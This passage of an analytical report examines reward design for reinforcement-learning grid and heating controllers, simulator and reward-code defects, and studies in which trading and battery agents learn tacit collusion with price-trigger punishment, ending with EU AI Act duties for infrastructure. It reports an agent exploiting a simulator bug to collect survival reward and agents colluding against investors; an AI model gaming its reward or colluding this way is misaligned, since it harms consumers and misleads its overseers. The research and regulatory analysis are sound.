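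This works only when a permitted action exists. If every action leaves some bus out of band, the formula compares actions by their number of violations and their losses, so a bus at 1.06 per unit counts the same as one at 1.15. The designer must then decide again which violation is worse. A learned policy also only approximates the best action, and a very large penalty can make the policy wasteful.

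Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this on a simulated Brussels house with a heat pump. The reward has the same form as in the voltage example, although a house is not critical infrastructure: minus the energy used, minus a weight times the degrees by which the temperature leaves its comfort band. The team trained two RL algorithms at each of twelve weights from 0.02 to 2, and ran a conventional optimisation solver at the same weights.

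At the lowest weights, the best-scoring behaviour was to leave the house unheated. Most of the change in energy use came between weights of about 0.05 and 0.4. At the top of the range, the three methods differed by at most 2 per cent in energy use. This suggests that the weight a company chose may matter more to a regulator than whether it uses RL or a solver.

The team also built versions meant to treat comfort as an absolute limit. In the RL versions, training automatically raised the penalty as long as violations remained. Some violations were unavoidable because the house could start outside the comfort band and had no cooling. In all ten training runs, the penalty therefore climbed to the researchers' ceiling of 100, so the limit was in effect a weight of 100.

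These versions used about 30 per cent more energy than the same algorithms at a weight of 2, and they still broke the comfort limits. One algorithm trained directly at a weight of 100 used 47 per cent more energy than at a weight of 2, and 24 per cent more than the simple conventional controller supplied with the simulation. Its discomfort fell from 13 to 4 kelvin-hours over two weeks (one kelvin-hour is one degree outside the band for one hour). A company's claim that its controller treats a limit as absolute therefore needs checking, since the training code may only give the limit a large weight.

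### The power network contests

Between 2019 and 2023, researchers competed in a series called Learning to Run a Power Network, led by the French grid operator RTE. Their agents had to keep a simulated grid running for days or weeks, in five-minute steps, while demand and renewable output changed. Some editions added scheduled maintenance or an opponent that disconnected lines. Agents could switch lines and rearrange connections inside substations, which costs much less than paying power stations to change their output. Later editions also allowed them to curtail wind and solar power and use batteries.

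The organisers of the 2020 contests scored agents on operating cost. They charged for energy lost in the lines and for changes to power stations' output. They also had to put a price on blackouts, which they did by charging for unmet demand. Research papers often report a simpler measure, how many time steps an agent keeps the grid running.

A typical failure begins with one overloaded line. Protection equipment disconnects it, its power moves to other lines, and some of those overload in turn. A blackout ends the run. An agent can also cause trouble by switching equipment it should have left alone. In tests by Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, a basic RL algorithm kept a 14-bus grid running for 1.1 per cent of a 28-day period, whereas taking no action kept it running for 10.5 per cent.

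Successful entrants therefore added a good deal of engineering to RL. Since the first contest, almost all have used a threshold below which the agent does nothing, and many simulate the most promising actions before choosing one. The 2022 winner adapted AlphaZero, the chess and Go program, which explores sequences of possible moves before it acts. Hand-written rule systems with no RL have also finished in the top three several times.

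Zetto and colleagues rebuilt the AlphaZero approach and compared six rewards on the 14-bus grid. They give figures for four of the rewards. Each figure is the average of the best results from four training runs.

| Reward | What earns a high score | Steps survived, out of 8,064 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | The grid is still running | 7,937 |
| Original AlphaZero reward | The busiest line has spare capacity and few lines are disconnected | 7,486 |
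| Losses | Little power is lost on the way to customers | 6,705 |
| Composite | A weighted sum of low costs, small overloads, a normal layout and spare capacity | 4,484 |

The survival reward kept the grid running for 98.4 per cent of the period. The composite reward, with weights of 30, 200, 20 and 3 on its four parts, kept it running for little more than half. The researchers suggest that conflicting aims among the four parts hindered the search. The comparison slightly favours the survival reward because it ranks rewards by survival, which is exactly what that reward measures. The survival reward gives the same score to a grid with high losses as to one with low losses, so its success does not show that a grid company should use it. The run with the losses reward also did not finish training in the time allowed.

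In earlier tests, however, van der Sar and colleagues compared several rewards, including the original AlphaZero one, and found little difference in how long the agents survived. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RL algorithm that picks an action without searching ahead. Their agents trained for about 100,000 interactions, against some 40 million steps for the AlphaZero approach. The effect of the reward may therefore depend on the algorithm and the amount of training, so a reward that proved harmless with one algorithm would need testing again with another.

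Performance also falls sharply on bigger grids. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, trained a second neural network to predict how heavily loaded the busiest line would be after each possible action. Their agent considers only the safest-looking actions, 512 out of about 73,000 on the largest grid, and adjusts the policy's score for each one:

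$$\text{final score}(a) = \text{policy score}(a) - \frac{\beta}{\tau}\,\text{predicted load}(a)$$

The designers set β and τ by hand. A large ratio between them makes the agent more cautious, whatever its reward. These numbers and the threshold at which the agent starts to act reflect choices about risk that do not appear in the reward, so a company that disclosed only the reward would leave them out.

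| Simulated grid | Added difficulties | PPO alone, steps survived | With predicted loads, steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | None | 1,679 | 2,017 |
| 36 substations | Maintenance | 1,391 | 1,774 |
| 118-bus system | Maintenance, more wind and solar, attacks on up to three lines at once | 113 | 435 |

Each run could last up to 2,017 steps, or seven days. On the largest grid, PPO alone lasted an average of nine and a half hours and the new method a day and a half. A version of the agent that won in 2023, limited to switching lines and substations, lasted two and a half days. None of the three came close to a full week on this grid, which is meant to resemble part of the French system around 2035, so the perfect score on 14 substations would have been a poor guide to performance here. Dogoulis and Cordy tested only five periods on each grid, and their agent made one change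 at a time, although the rules allowed several.

### Voltage control on a model of New England

Voltage controllers have held up better as the models became more realistic, at least in the study by Shi and colleagues. They used a standard 14-bus grid, an artificial 200-bus grid based on Illinois, and ISO New England's own model, which they reduced from about 21,000 buses to about 1,200 by merging those connected only by circuit breakers. The controllers had an easier task than the contest agents, since they only had to correct the voltages in one snapshot, not keep a grid running for days.

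On the New England model, the team trained a controller on 20 selected outages of one or two lines, then tested it on ten new outages in 5,000 scenarios. It cleared every voltage violation on its first attempt. On the 200-bus grid, an algorithm limited to 625 fixed combinations of set points adapted less well to outages than one that could choose any value.

These results are encouraging, but the study did not combine its hardest tests. The errors in the line data, which made the controllers less effective at reducing losses, affected only the 14-bus and 200-bus grids, so the study does not show how a controller trained on a faulty New England model would perform. The researchers also chose the outages themselves. A grid with 3,400 branches has 3,400 possible single outages and about 5.8 million possible pairs, so thirty successes are weak evidence about how a controller would handle the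 worst of them. In some of the cases with the original 20 outages, losing the line removed the violation, so the controller had nothing to do. The researchers created the scenarios by varying demand and generation statistically, and they did not compare the controllers with a conventional one.

### The written reward and the running reward

A published reward formula may differ from the reward that trained the policy. In *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026) audited their own software, which trains controllers to send electric cars to charging stations in Rabat and Tangier. They found five defects that caused no error message and left the results looking plausible.

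One defect made the penalty for detours negligible when a car finished charging. The designers had given the penalty a weight of 1, comparable to the weights of 1.5 to 5 on the other terms. However, the software had already rescaled the distance to a number between 0 and 1, and the reward code then divided it by 10,000 as if it were still in metres, so the penalty could never exceed 0.0001. Anyone reading the formula would have concluded that the controller took detours into account at that point, when in practice it ignored them. The mistake did not affect the separate reward that the software calculated while a car was still driving.

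Another defect made the software count a rejected car again, and add another penalty, every second until the car found a place. In one test the software recorded an average of 9,402 rejections for 75 cars. Moumni and colleagues did not isolate the effect of these reward errors on waiting times or energy delivered, so the harm is uncertain. But an auditor who asked only for the formula would have missed both errors. Finding them would require the code that ran or, better, a log of each term's value during training.

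Rewards also change during development. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version of the work that led to the Jiangsu prototype. In the first two experiments on a 14-bus grid, the reward for a case was the average over all the controller's attempts. In the third, the controller received 200 points for fixing the voltages with a single action, and no reward while any violation remained. The change favours quick and complete repairs over partial ones. The paper documents this change, but a company that kept only its final formula would have no record of a similar decision.

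Judging by the available counts, few researchers seem to choose or check their rewards systematically. Liebeskind and colleagues cite Togashi's 2025 review of 79 studies of heating and cooling control, which found 68 reward structures with weights chosen by trial. Moumni and colleagues examined ten earlier works and found that three, all on road traffic or RL in general, reported checks on the reward code. None of the four works on electric-car charging clearly reported such a check. The team drew its sample from its own paper's citations and calls it representative but not exhaustive. Neither count shows how many energy papers publish their full reward, which would measure disclosure more directly.

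Examples of rewards derived from operating rules or from the people affected are harder to find. Shi and colleagues added the bonus for unmoved transformers because grid operators want to intervene as little as possible, but they tried several values rather than calculating one from maintenance costs. A utility could do that calculation. It could also take the weights for restoring power from an approved list of priority customers, so that the regulator could check the weights against the list.

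### How much testing can catch

Engineers can reasonably reply to much of this evidence that few of these faulty policies would reach a control room. Anyone who measured journey times in the traffic simulator would have noticed the stranded cars, and a standard damping calculation would have exposed the controller trained with a damping weight of zero. Before an action takes effect, a power-flow calculation can check its results and a runtime shield can block it. Papadopoulos and colleagues also prevented their controller from choosing impossible actions, such as running a generator above its maximum output, and fixed limits like these work even if the reward is badly wrong.

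In the opening example, a shield that forbids violations would rule out action B whatever the value of p. The reward would still determine the choice among actions that stay within every limit, including how much wear to accept for lower losses and which streets sit closest to the upper voltage limit. When every action breaks some limit, as can happen after a major fault, the shield needs its own ranking of those actions.

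Tests also catch only what someone has chosen to measure. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward, by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. A perfect detector would always rank a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, and guessing would do so half the time. The three detectors they describe ranked the policies correctly between 45 and 89 per cent of the time, and each did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one of five tasks.

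A bug in the simulator can hide a faulty policy. In the video game, some policies exploited a bug that held their plane still at the start of a level while the game continued, so they collected the reward for surviving without firing a shot. Testing them again in the same simulator would only have confirmed the high score. In a later version of the electric-car software, vehicles that had finished charging never left, so the stations stayed full through 585 consecutive recorded episodes. Moumni and colleagues noticed only when they compared their own records with the simulator's direct count of vehicles. Power-flow software is much older and better tested than either simulator, but the code that connects it to a training algorithm is usually new.

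Simulated conditions can also be easier than real ones. Liebeskind and colleagues gave their controllers perfect weather forecasts. Papadopoulos and colleagues varied each demand independently, whereas a real cold spell raises demand across a whole region at once. Companies can reduce this problem by replaying years of their own records, but those records will contain few examples of the rare combinations of conditions that cause blackouts, and none of equipment not yet installed.

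People's reactions are harder still to simulate. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a learning thermostat. As it changes the temperature of a home, the occupants change their clothes and habits, and other appliances may use more electricity. The reward includes none of these effects, and they eventually alter the conditions in which the thermostat works. Similarly, a grid controller that repeatedly curtailed the same households' solar panels might lead them to buy batteries, which a simulator with fixed patterns of demand would not show.

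Better simulators would help with most of these problems, but not with choosing the penalty p. A simulation might show that a penalty of 5 saves 2,000 megawatt-hours a year compared with a penalty of 7, but leaves one town outside its voltage band for 300 hours. The company and its regulator have to decide whether the saving justifies those hours, and the regulator can take part only if it knows that the penalty exists.

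## Simulated markets in which trading agents learn to collude

A regulator who knew every term of a controller's reward could still fail to foresee how several controllers will interact. In a market, each firm may train its agent only on the firm's own trading profit, which no regulator objects to, yet the agents may settle on trades that earn more than competition would allow. Economists call this tacit collusion when the firms have made no agreement. Almost all the evidence that RL can produce it comes from simulations.

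Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, built one of the most detailed simulations of a financial market in which trading agents learn to collude.

### A market with two informed traders

In each period of the simulation, traders deal in an asset that expires at the end of the period, like an option on its last day. Its value at expiry varies randomly around an average of 1. Four groups take part:

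- Two speculators know the coming value and choose how much to buy or sell.
- Noise traders place random orders, for reasons unrelated to the value.
- Information-insensitive investors ignore news, buying when the price is below 1 and selling when it is above.
- A market maker sees the combined order of the speculators and noise traders, but not who placed what, and sets the price.

With the paper's main settings, each unit that the speculators buy raises the price by about 0.002. Suppose the value will be 2. The paper's formulas then give these results, leaving out noise:

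| Speculator A buys | Speculator B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 | 167 | 1.67 | 56 | 56 |
| 125 | 125 | 1.50 | 63 | 63 |
| 167 | 125 | 1.58 | 69 | 52 |

The top row is the competitive outcome, in which neither speculator could gain by changing only its own order. A cartel would choose the middle row, because smaller orders push the price up less and leave more profit on each unit. A cartel is hard to sustain because, as the bottom row shows, A gains by returning to the larger order while B holds back.

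Dou and colleagues place the speculators' average profit, π, on a scale between the competitive level, π_N, and the cartel level, π_M:

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N}$$

A score of 0 means full competition and a score of 1 a perfect cartel.

### How the speculators learn

Each speculator is a separate program that uses Q-learning, one of the simplest RL algorithms. It keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from placing each order size in each situation. A situation consists of the last period's price, the last period's value and the current value. The two programs do not exchange messages or observe each other's orders.

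The researchers allowed ten possible values, 31 prices and 15 order sizes, so each table has 46,500 entries. After every period, the program updates the entry it has just used:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\big(\text{profit} + \rho \times \text{best entry in the next situation}\big)$$

The weight α on the latest result is 0.01 in the main experiments, and the discount factor ρ is 0.95. The programs choose orders at random at first, but over time they explore less and increasingly pick the order with the highest entry.

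Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times and stopped only when the strategies had stayed the same for a million periods in a row. This took about 20 million to 50 billion periods, depending on the experiment.

### Punishment after a price signal

With very little noise trading, the average score was about 0.75. Because a perfect cartel of two speculators earns only 12.5 per cent more than two competing speculators do, this score means that profits were about 10 per cent above the competitive level. Each speculator earned about 54 per period at the expense of the information-insensitive investors, who lost about 108. By the paper's formulas, competing speculators would have earned about 49 each, so collusion accounts for roughly 10 of the 108 that the investors lost.

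The score alone is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two speculators who chose at random among the 15 permitted order sizes would score about 0.68. Those sizes range from slightly below the cartel's to slightly above the competitive size. The tests of how the trained speculators react to one another are much more convincing.

In one test, the researchers forced one speculator to trade more aggressively for a single period. It earned more than usual and the other earned less. In the next period, on average, both traded aggressively and both earned less than usual. Economists call this response punishment because it makes the original deviation less attractive.

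In another test, the researchers moved the price with an unexpected noise order. An order 0.25 per cent the size of a speculator's usual order produced no reaction. Orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent all led to similarly aggressive trading in the next period and a weaker effect in the one after. This pattern closely resembles a price-trigger strategy, which the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter described in 1984 as a way for firms to sustain collusion when they cannot see one another's actions. Each firm holds back until the price crosses a threshold, then competes hard for a while.

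The researchers also removed the last period's price from what the programs observed. The score fell to zero, which is strong evidence that the reaction to past prices sustained the extra profit.

The programs reach this pattern without any representation of a rival or a threat. Early in training, large orders have the highest entries because they do well against a rival that trades at random. Once both programs place large orders, prices move a long way and profits fall, so the entries for large orders after a big price move drop. That lowers the value of any order that leads to a big price move. After a moderate price move, the entries for large orders therefore fall below those for small ones, and both programs switch to small orders. Price moves then stay moderate, which keeps the pattern going. After a big price move, a large order is still the best choice in the table, and this acts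 as the punishment.

### A shared bias towards timid trading

The price-trigger pattern appears only when noise trading is low and information-insensitive investors have a large presence, because prices otherwise reveal too little about what the speculators did. In other markets, the speculators still earned more than they would have under competition, but for a different reason.

If noise traders in the same example also happen to buy 200 units, the price rises by 0.4. Each speculator then loses 11 if both bought 167 units, but still makes 12.5 if both bought 125. Bad luck therefore reduces the profit on large orders more. After a run of losses, the entry for a large order may fall so low that the program stops choosing it, and the entry then stays wrong because nothing updates it. Good luck has no such lasting effect, because the program keeps using an order that has done well, and later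 results eventually correct the average. Both programs end up trading too little, which happens to increase both their profits.

When Dou and colleagues forced one speculator to trade aggressively in a noisy market, the other did not react. Dou and colleagues call the price-trigger pattern "artificial intelligence" and the learning bias "artificial stupidity". In both cases, prices were less informative and the market was less able to absorb large orders.

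More noise in the market weakens price-trigger collusion but strengthens the bias. Giving future profits more weight strengthens price-trigger collusion but has little effect on the bias. The bias depends mainly on α. In the noisy market, the score was 0.1 to 0.2 at the lowest α tested and 0.8 to 0.9 at the highest. Random choice would score about 0.68, so the highest scores point to a real bias. The lowest scores suggest that more careful training would remove most of it.

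Whether the bias counts as collusion depends on the definition. Dou and colleagues require only that profits exceed the competitive level and that each trader could gain in the short run, at the others' expense, by deviating. In the July 2025 version of their paper, they concede that the bias may not count as collusion in the terminology of Emilio Calvano and colleagues, whose influential 2020 study of pricing algorithms looked for punishment of such deviations. The distinction matters for accountability because a firm could have prevented a training error by itself, whereas price-trigger collusion depends on how two firms' agents respond to each other.

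Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a 2026 paper for the European Central Bank's forum, is the team's latest account and adds a follow-up study of programs that plan ahead instead of only reacting to past results. When good news arrived, these programs pushed the price above the asset's value and then sold to traders who follow trends. The resulting swings could make a market unstable, a more serious harm than a modest loss of competition. Goldstein argues that regulators may need to stop relying on evidence of communication or intent when the traders are algorithms.

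### Evidence from other trading agents

More advanced algorithms can produce similar results. In *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game*, Lillo and Macrì (2026) trained two deep RL agents to sell large holdings of the same share. Each sale lowers the price for both, so both do better if neither sells too quickly. The agents ended up close to the best joint outcome, even when the market's volatility differed from that in training.

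Lower costs alone do not show what sustains them, so Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, looked for punishment between agents. They trained ten pairs of agents with PPO, the algorithm used in several of the grid experiments. Each agent had to sell 100 units in ten steps and observed only past prices and its own trades. Both agents in every pair had lower costs than the competitive benchmark.

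The researchers then replaced one agent's opening trade with one that would have been profitable if the other had not reacted. The other agent sold faster over the next few steps, which lowered the price while the deviating agent still had units to sell. In all 10,000 test cases, the deviating agent lost more from this punishment than it gained from the deviation. Punishing cost the other agent almost nothing on average. Its sales changed by at most about a tenth of a unit per step, against average sales of ten units, so someone reading the trading record would probably not notice.

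However, that market had practically no random price movement. Real share prices move constantly for reasons unrelated to any one seller, and Koulouris and Campajola say the result needs testing with more noise and more agents. Similarly, the price-trigger pattern in the Dou study prevailed only while typical noise orders were no more than a few per cent of the size of a speculator's own orders.

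By contrast, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (Wang, Ventre and Polukarov, 2025) found no evidence of collusion, probably because the share price followed a random path that the agents could not influence. Its agents are market makers, which offer to buy at one price and sell at a higher one, and earn the difference, called the spread. When two profit-seeking agents competed, one took 63 per cent of the trades and their quotes did not converge.

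This is useful evidence that collusion is not inevitable, but collusion had little chance to develop because one agent's policy was fixed while the other trained, so the two never adapted to each other. The study also has no competitive benchmark for the spread. Two copies of the same agent quoted an average spread of 4.24, slightly wider than the 4.19 that one copy quoted alone, and earned about 220 each. When an agent trained to reduce its opponent's profit replaced one copy, the spread narrowed to 3.65. The new agent earned 234 and the remaining copy 105. A copy that quoted a tighter spread would thus have earned more at the other's expense, which meets the second half of the Dou definition.

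### Electricity bids and batteries

Everyone who uses electricity pays when power markets fail. Suppose two companies each own a large battery, which they charge at night at €40 per megawatt-hour and discharge in the evening. The evening price would be €100 per megawatt-hour without them and falls by €0.25 for each megawatt-hour they sell. If they compete, each sells 80 megawatt-hours and the price is €60. If they hold back as a cartel would, each sells 60 and the price is €70. Each company's profit rises from €1,600 to €1,800, and everyone buying at the evening price pays €10 more per megawatt-hour.

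In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023), Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin simulated a market in which battery agents learned to make decisions that looked collusive. According to Lillo and Macrì, the agents also reacted to deviations as if to punish them. Abada and Lambin nevertheless suspected that poor exploration during training was the cause. In a later study with Nikolay Tchakarov, they found that simple Q-learning agents could get stuck cooperating if they had not tried enough alternatives, while more sophisticated algorithms did not collude.

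In August 2026 Jakub Seredyński and Georgios Tsaousoglou published a study of agents that bid in simulated electricity markets. According to Koulouris and Campajola, the agents bid punitively for a time after a deviation and then returned to their earlier bids, but only in some market configurations. The electricity evidence therefore resembles the financial evidence. Agents can learn to punish, but apparent collusion can also come from bad training. A regulator would need to know which had happened, because better training would solve only the second problem.

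### Is it collusion at all?

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (August 2025), the columnist Aaron Brown argues that the Dou study gives a sinister name to ordinary market behaviour. He counts 322 uses of variants of "collusion" in the study's 44 pages and asks how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent.

Brown is right that the word suggests guilt. Traders who have lost money on large orders often place smaller ones, and no law requires anyone to trade aggressively on good information. A shop that matches its rival's prices because a price war would hurt both is usually not breaking the law either. Brown's objection is most persuasive for the learning bias, in which neither speculator reacts to the other.

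But harm does not depend on wrongdoing, since the investors in the simulation lose the same amount whether the speculators hold back by agreement or by habit. Human traders find tacit collusion difficult to sustain, especially when they cannot see one another's orders, which is partly why the law has been able to concentrate on communication. If software makes tacit collusion easier, a rule that worked tolerably well for people could miss much more of the harm.

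### Intent and agreement in the law

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, but courts do not treat parallel behaviour alone as a conspiracy. EU law also covers "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination, but leaves each firm free to adapt to what it expects its rivals to do. Two firms whose agents learned separately to hold back from competing would probably not have broken either rule.

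Market-abuse law is less uniform. The main US prohibitions on securities manipulation require a wrongful purpose or state of mind, and the federal rule for wholesale electricity requires at least recklessness. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation does not generally require intent, although a separate directive on criminal penalties does. The regulation covers orders likely to give misleading signals or hold a price at an artificial level, so a regulator could plausibly use it against the pump-and-sell pattern in Goldstein's follow-up study. It would be harder to apply to timid trading, because a small order gives no obviously false signal.

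Suppose a regulator investigates two firms whose agents behave like the speculators in the low-noise market. Each firm fully discloses its agent's reward, which is simply trading profit, and has complete records of every order and every version of its policy. Each can also truthfully say that its staff never contacted the other firm or wanted to restrain competition. The regulator can establish what happened from the disclosures and records, but the conduct may not fit any offence, and each firm can say that the result depended on the other's agent.

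Records would still help, because the regulator could rerun an archived policy, change only the last period's price and see whether the agent places larger orders after a big move. In the simulation, larger orders would suggest collusion, because the value in one period has no bearing on the next. But in a real market, a big price move often carries news, so an honest trader has good reason to respond. The regulator would need to distinguish collusion from a response to news, perhaps by running both firms' policies together.

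In *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (2021), the legal scholar Alessio Azzutti and his co-authors Wolf-Georg Ringe and H. Siegfried Stiehl argue that opaque trading algorithms can undermine market-abuse laws that depend on traditional tests such as intent and causation. Intent is missing if nobody chose the strategy, and causation is hard to prove if experts cannot explain why the algorithm placed an order or if several algorithms together caused the harm.

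In *AI Trading and the Limits of EU Law Enforcement in Deterring Market Manipulation* (2022), Azzutti later proposed changes to EU law. The definition of manipulation would centre on harm, and a "multi-layered" liability regime would replace the search for a single culprit. Private "bounty-hunters" would help public authorities find cases. The bounty-hunters would address a real difficulty, since the effects of a few agents may be visible only to somebody who looks for them full time.

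Liability for effects would remove the need to prove what anyone intended, but a court would have to decide how much harm is too much. Dou and colleagues can calculate the competitive profit because they wrote the market's equations. Nobody has those equations for a real market, where an extra profit of 10 per cent could come from better forecasts or good luck rather than collusion, so a firm might face penalties for forecasting well. This risk is smaller for electricity, where regulators often know generators' fuel costs and can compare them with bids.

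Liability for inadequate testing would instead depend on whether the firm took reasonable care before it deployed the agent. This suits the learning bias well, because a firm could check whether its agent had tried enough alternatives and whether larger orders would have been more profitable, and it would usually want to know anyway. Price-trigger collusion is harder to test for, because a firm does not have its rivals' policies. It could test its agent against copies of itself and a range of substitutes, but an agent that passed might still collude with one left out of the tests. The firm would also have a reason not to look very hard, because the collusion is profitable.

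The economist Joseph Harrington proposed another approach in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), which is to prohibit pricing algorithms with certain properties, such as punishing a rival that cuts its price, whether or not anyone intended them. Authorities could test for those properties by feeding an algorithm different data and watching its output. They would not have to estimate the competitive price, but they would miss timid trading that involves no punishment.

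Whichever rule applied, the trading firm or generator that profits from an agent would be the natural party to answer for it. If several firms bought the same agent from one supplier, there would be a good case for holding the supplier accountable too. Dou and colleagues compare this arrangement to a hub-and-spoke cartel, in which competitors coordinate through a common supplier. Their speculators all used the same algorithm, though the two still colluded when their values of α differed.

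### What trading firms actually use

There is little public evidence about RL in trading firms. Goldstein states that no available data show which market participants rely on which algorithms. Dou and colleagues cite Nasdaq's order type, RL trading bots on digital platforms and the adoption of AI by leading hedge funds. Of these, only the controller in Nasdaq's order type has a detailed public file, and it sets a waiting time instead of trading for profit. "AI" at a hedge fund may mean a model that forecasts prices or processes news.

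A few banks have described RL tools that carry out clients' orders. JPMorgan began using one called LOXM in 2017, and the Royal Bank of Canada's investment bank launched another, Aiden, in 2020. The tools' task resembles the selling problem that Lillo and Macrì simulated, but neither bank has published records that would show how its tool responds to other firms' agents.

Lillo and Macrì cite an estimate that algorithms drove about 92 per cent of foreign-exchange trading in 2019, but most trading algorithms follow rules that people wrote, so figures for automation as a whole are weak evidence about RL. The best-known evidence of higher prices in a real market comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that margins rose at competing stations after they appeared to adopt pricing software. The researchers inferred adoption from changes in the stations' pricing and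 could not tell whether the software used RL.

Goldstein argues that simulations of algorithms apply to real markets more readily than experiments on people, because being in a laboratory does not itself change how an algorithm behaves. But the simulated market must still resemble a real one. The speculators in the Dou study had exact information about the asset's value, faced the same market for millions of periods and chose from 15 orders. In most of the experiments, each had only one rival. The score fell when the researchers increased the number of speculators beyond four in the low-noise market.

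Training time is another obstacle. If each period lasted one second of a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, 20 million periods would take more than three years, and 50 billion would take about 8,500 years. Firms would therefore have to train most agents of this kind in private simulators, where they would not meet their real rivals. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn tested how pricing agents behave against rivals they had not trained with. Agents that had learned to collude with their training partners competed normally against unfamiliar ones, but collusion was more durable when the agents' strategies were restricted. It would be more worrying if two firms bought copies of the same pre-trained agent, because each copy would already have trained against an agent like the one it met.

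## What the law requires of infrastructure controllers

Laws against collusion and market abuse apply once somebody suspects harm. An investigator then depends on the records the company was already required to keep and the responsibilities it was required to assign. The European Union's AI law will impose such duties for some infrastructure. The rules for North American power companies and European trading firms rarely mention AI, but they still apply when a company uses a learning controller.

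### The EU's category for critical infrastructure

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as software that infers from its inputs how to produce decisions or recommendations that can affect its surroundings, which includes a trained policy. The heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists as high-risk any AI meant to serve as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Data centres can count as digital infrastructure, but chemical plants and stock exchanges are not on the list. The controllers at Yokkaichi and Nasdaq would therefore fall outside this category even if they worked in the EU.

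The Act divides the duties between a provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market or into service, and a deployer, which uses it. In the Wednesday example, the vendor is the provider and the utility is the deployer. A utility that built its own controller would be both.

The provider of a high-risk controller must prepare technical documentation before the controller enters service. Annex IV requires it to cover the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise for, and the relevance of its parameters. An inspector could reasonably expect to find the reward's terms and weights there, although the Act does not mention rewards or discount factors. The documentation is for the authorities, not the public. If documents and tests are not enough to judge compliance, the authorities can also demand the source code.

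The rules on logs are less specific. The provider must build the controller to record events automatically throughout its life, and the provider and deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, but the Act lists their required contents in detail only for remote biometric identification. A provider could argue that a voltage controller's log need not include the full observation, the actions the controller rejected or the policy version, even though nobody could reconstruct Wednesday's event without them.

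The provider must design the controller so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, resist automation bias and override or stop it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under these rules, it would be hard to defend a display that doesn't show when a new policy arrives, or an arrangement in which operators phone a colleague to ask whether they may switch the controller off, as some did at Yokkaichi.

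Providers must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. Twenty minutes of high voltage would probably not trigger the two-day deadline, but the damaged boilers might count as serious harm to property. Fines for breaching the main duties can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

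The Act gives the public less information and fewer rights for infrastructure than for most other high-risk uses. Providers register these systems nationally instead of in the EU's public database. Deployers do not have to assess the effects on fundamental rights, and the people affected have no right under the Act to an explanation of a decision. Secrecy improves security, since a public list of grid controllers would help an attacker. But it also means the people affected depend on a regulator choosing to ask about a system, and providers assess their own compliance before launch.

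### What counts as a safety component

These requirements apply only if the controller is a safety component. Under the original Act, a component qualified if it fulfilled a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangered the health and safety of people or property. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, keeps the failure test but narrows the definition of a safety function. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property.

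The amendment also adds two rules to Article 6 of the Act. Under Article 6(1a), AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation is not a safety component. Under Article 6(1b), however, such AI is a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

On its wording, this narrowing applies to infrastructure as well as to products such as lifts or medical devices. Article 6(1a) applies "for the purposes of this Regulation, including paragraph 1 of this Article". Paragraph 1 is the rule about products, so the word "including" would be pointless if the change covered only products. The revised definition is also among the Act's general definitions. Some summaries give the impression that the change concerns only products. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*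 (2026), for example, says that products whose AI merely assists users or optimises performance will not automatically face high-risk duties.

DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, contrasts AI that optimises a factory's energy use with AI that detects dangerous overheating and triggers a shutdown. A voltage controller falls between the two. The Jiangsu prototype had to cut losses, which is optimisation, and to hold voltages within limits, which protects equipment. A European provider that stated both purposes could hardly claim that its controller was used solely for non-safety aspects. A provider that stated only loss reduction, and left other software to enforce the voltage limits, would have a better claim, and the controller's status would then depend on what happens when it fails.

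The general definition covers danger to property as well as people, but Article 6(1b) mentions only "health and safety". If a loss-reducing controller could ruin boilers but not hurt anyone, its provider could argue that Article 6(1a) excludes it and Article 6(1b) does not bring it back in. A regulator could reply that overvoltage starts fires and that blackouts endanger people who rely on medical equipment at home.

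A runtime shield may affect whether the policy counts as a safety component. If a conventional power-flow check reliably blocks every dangerous set point, a failure of the policy endangers nobody, so the policy may not qualify. The check may not be AI, in which case the Act does not apply to it either. This result is defensible as safety law because the danger is lower, but it also means that nobody has to document the reward, which still determines how the controller treats different customers within the limits the check enforces.

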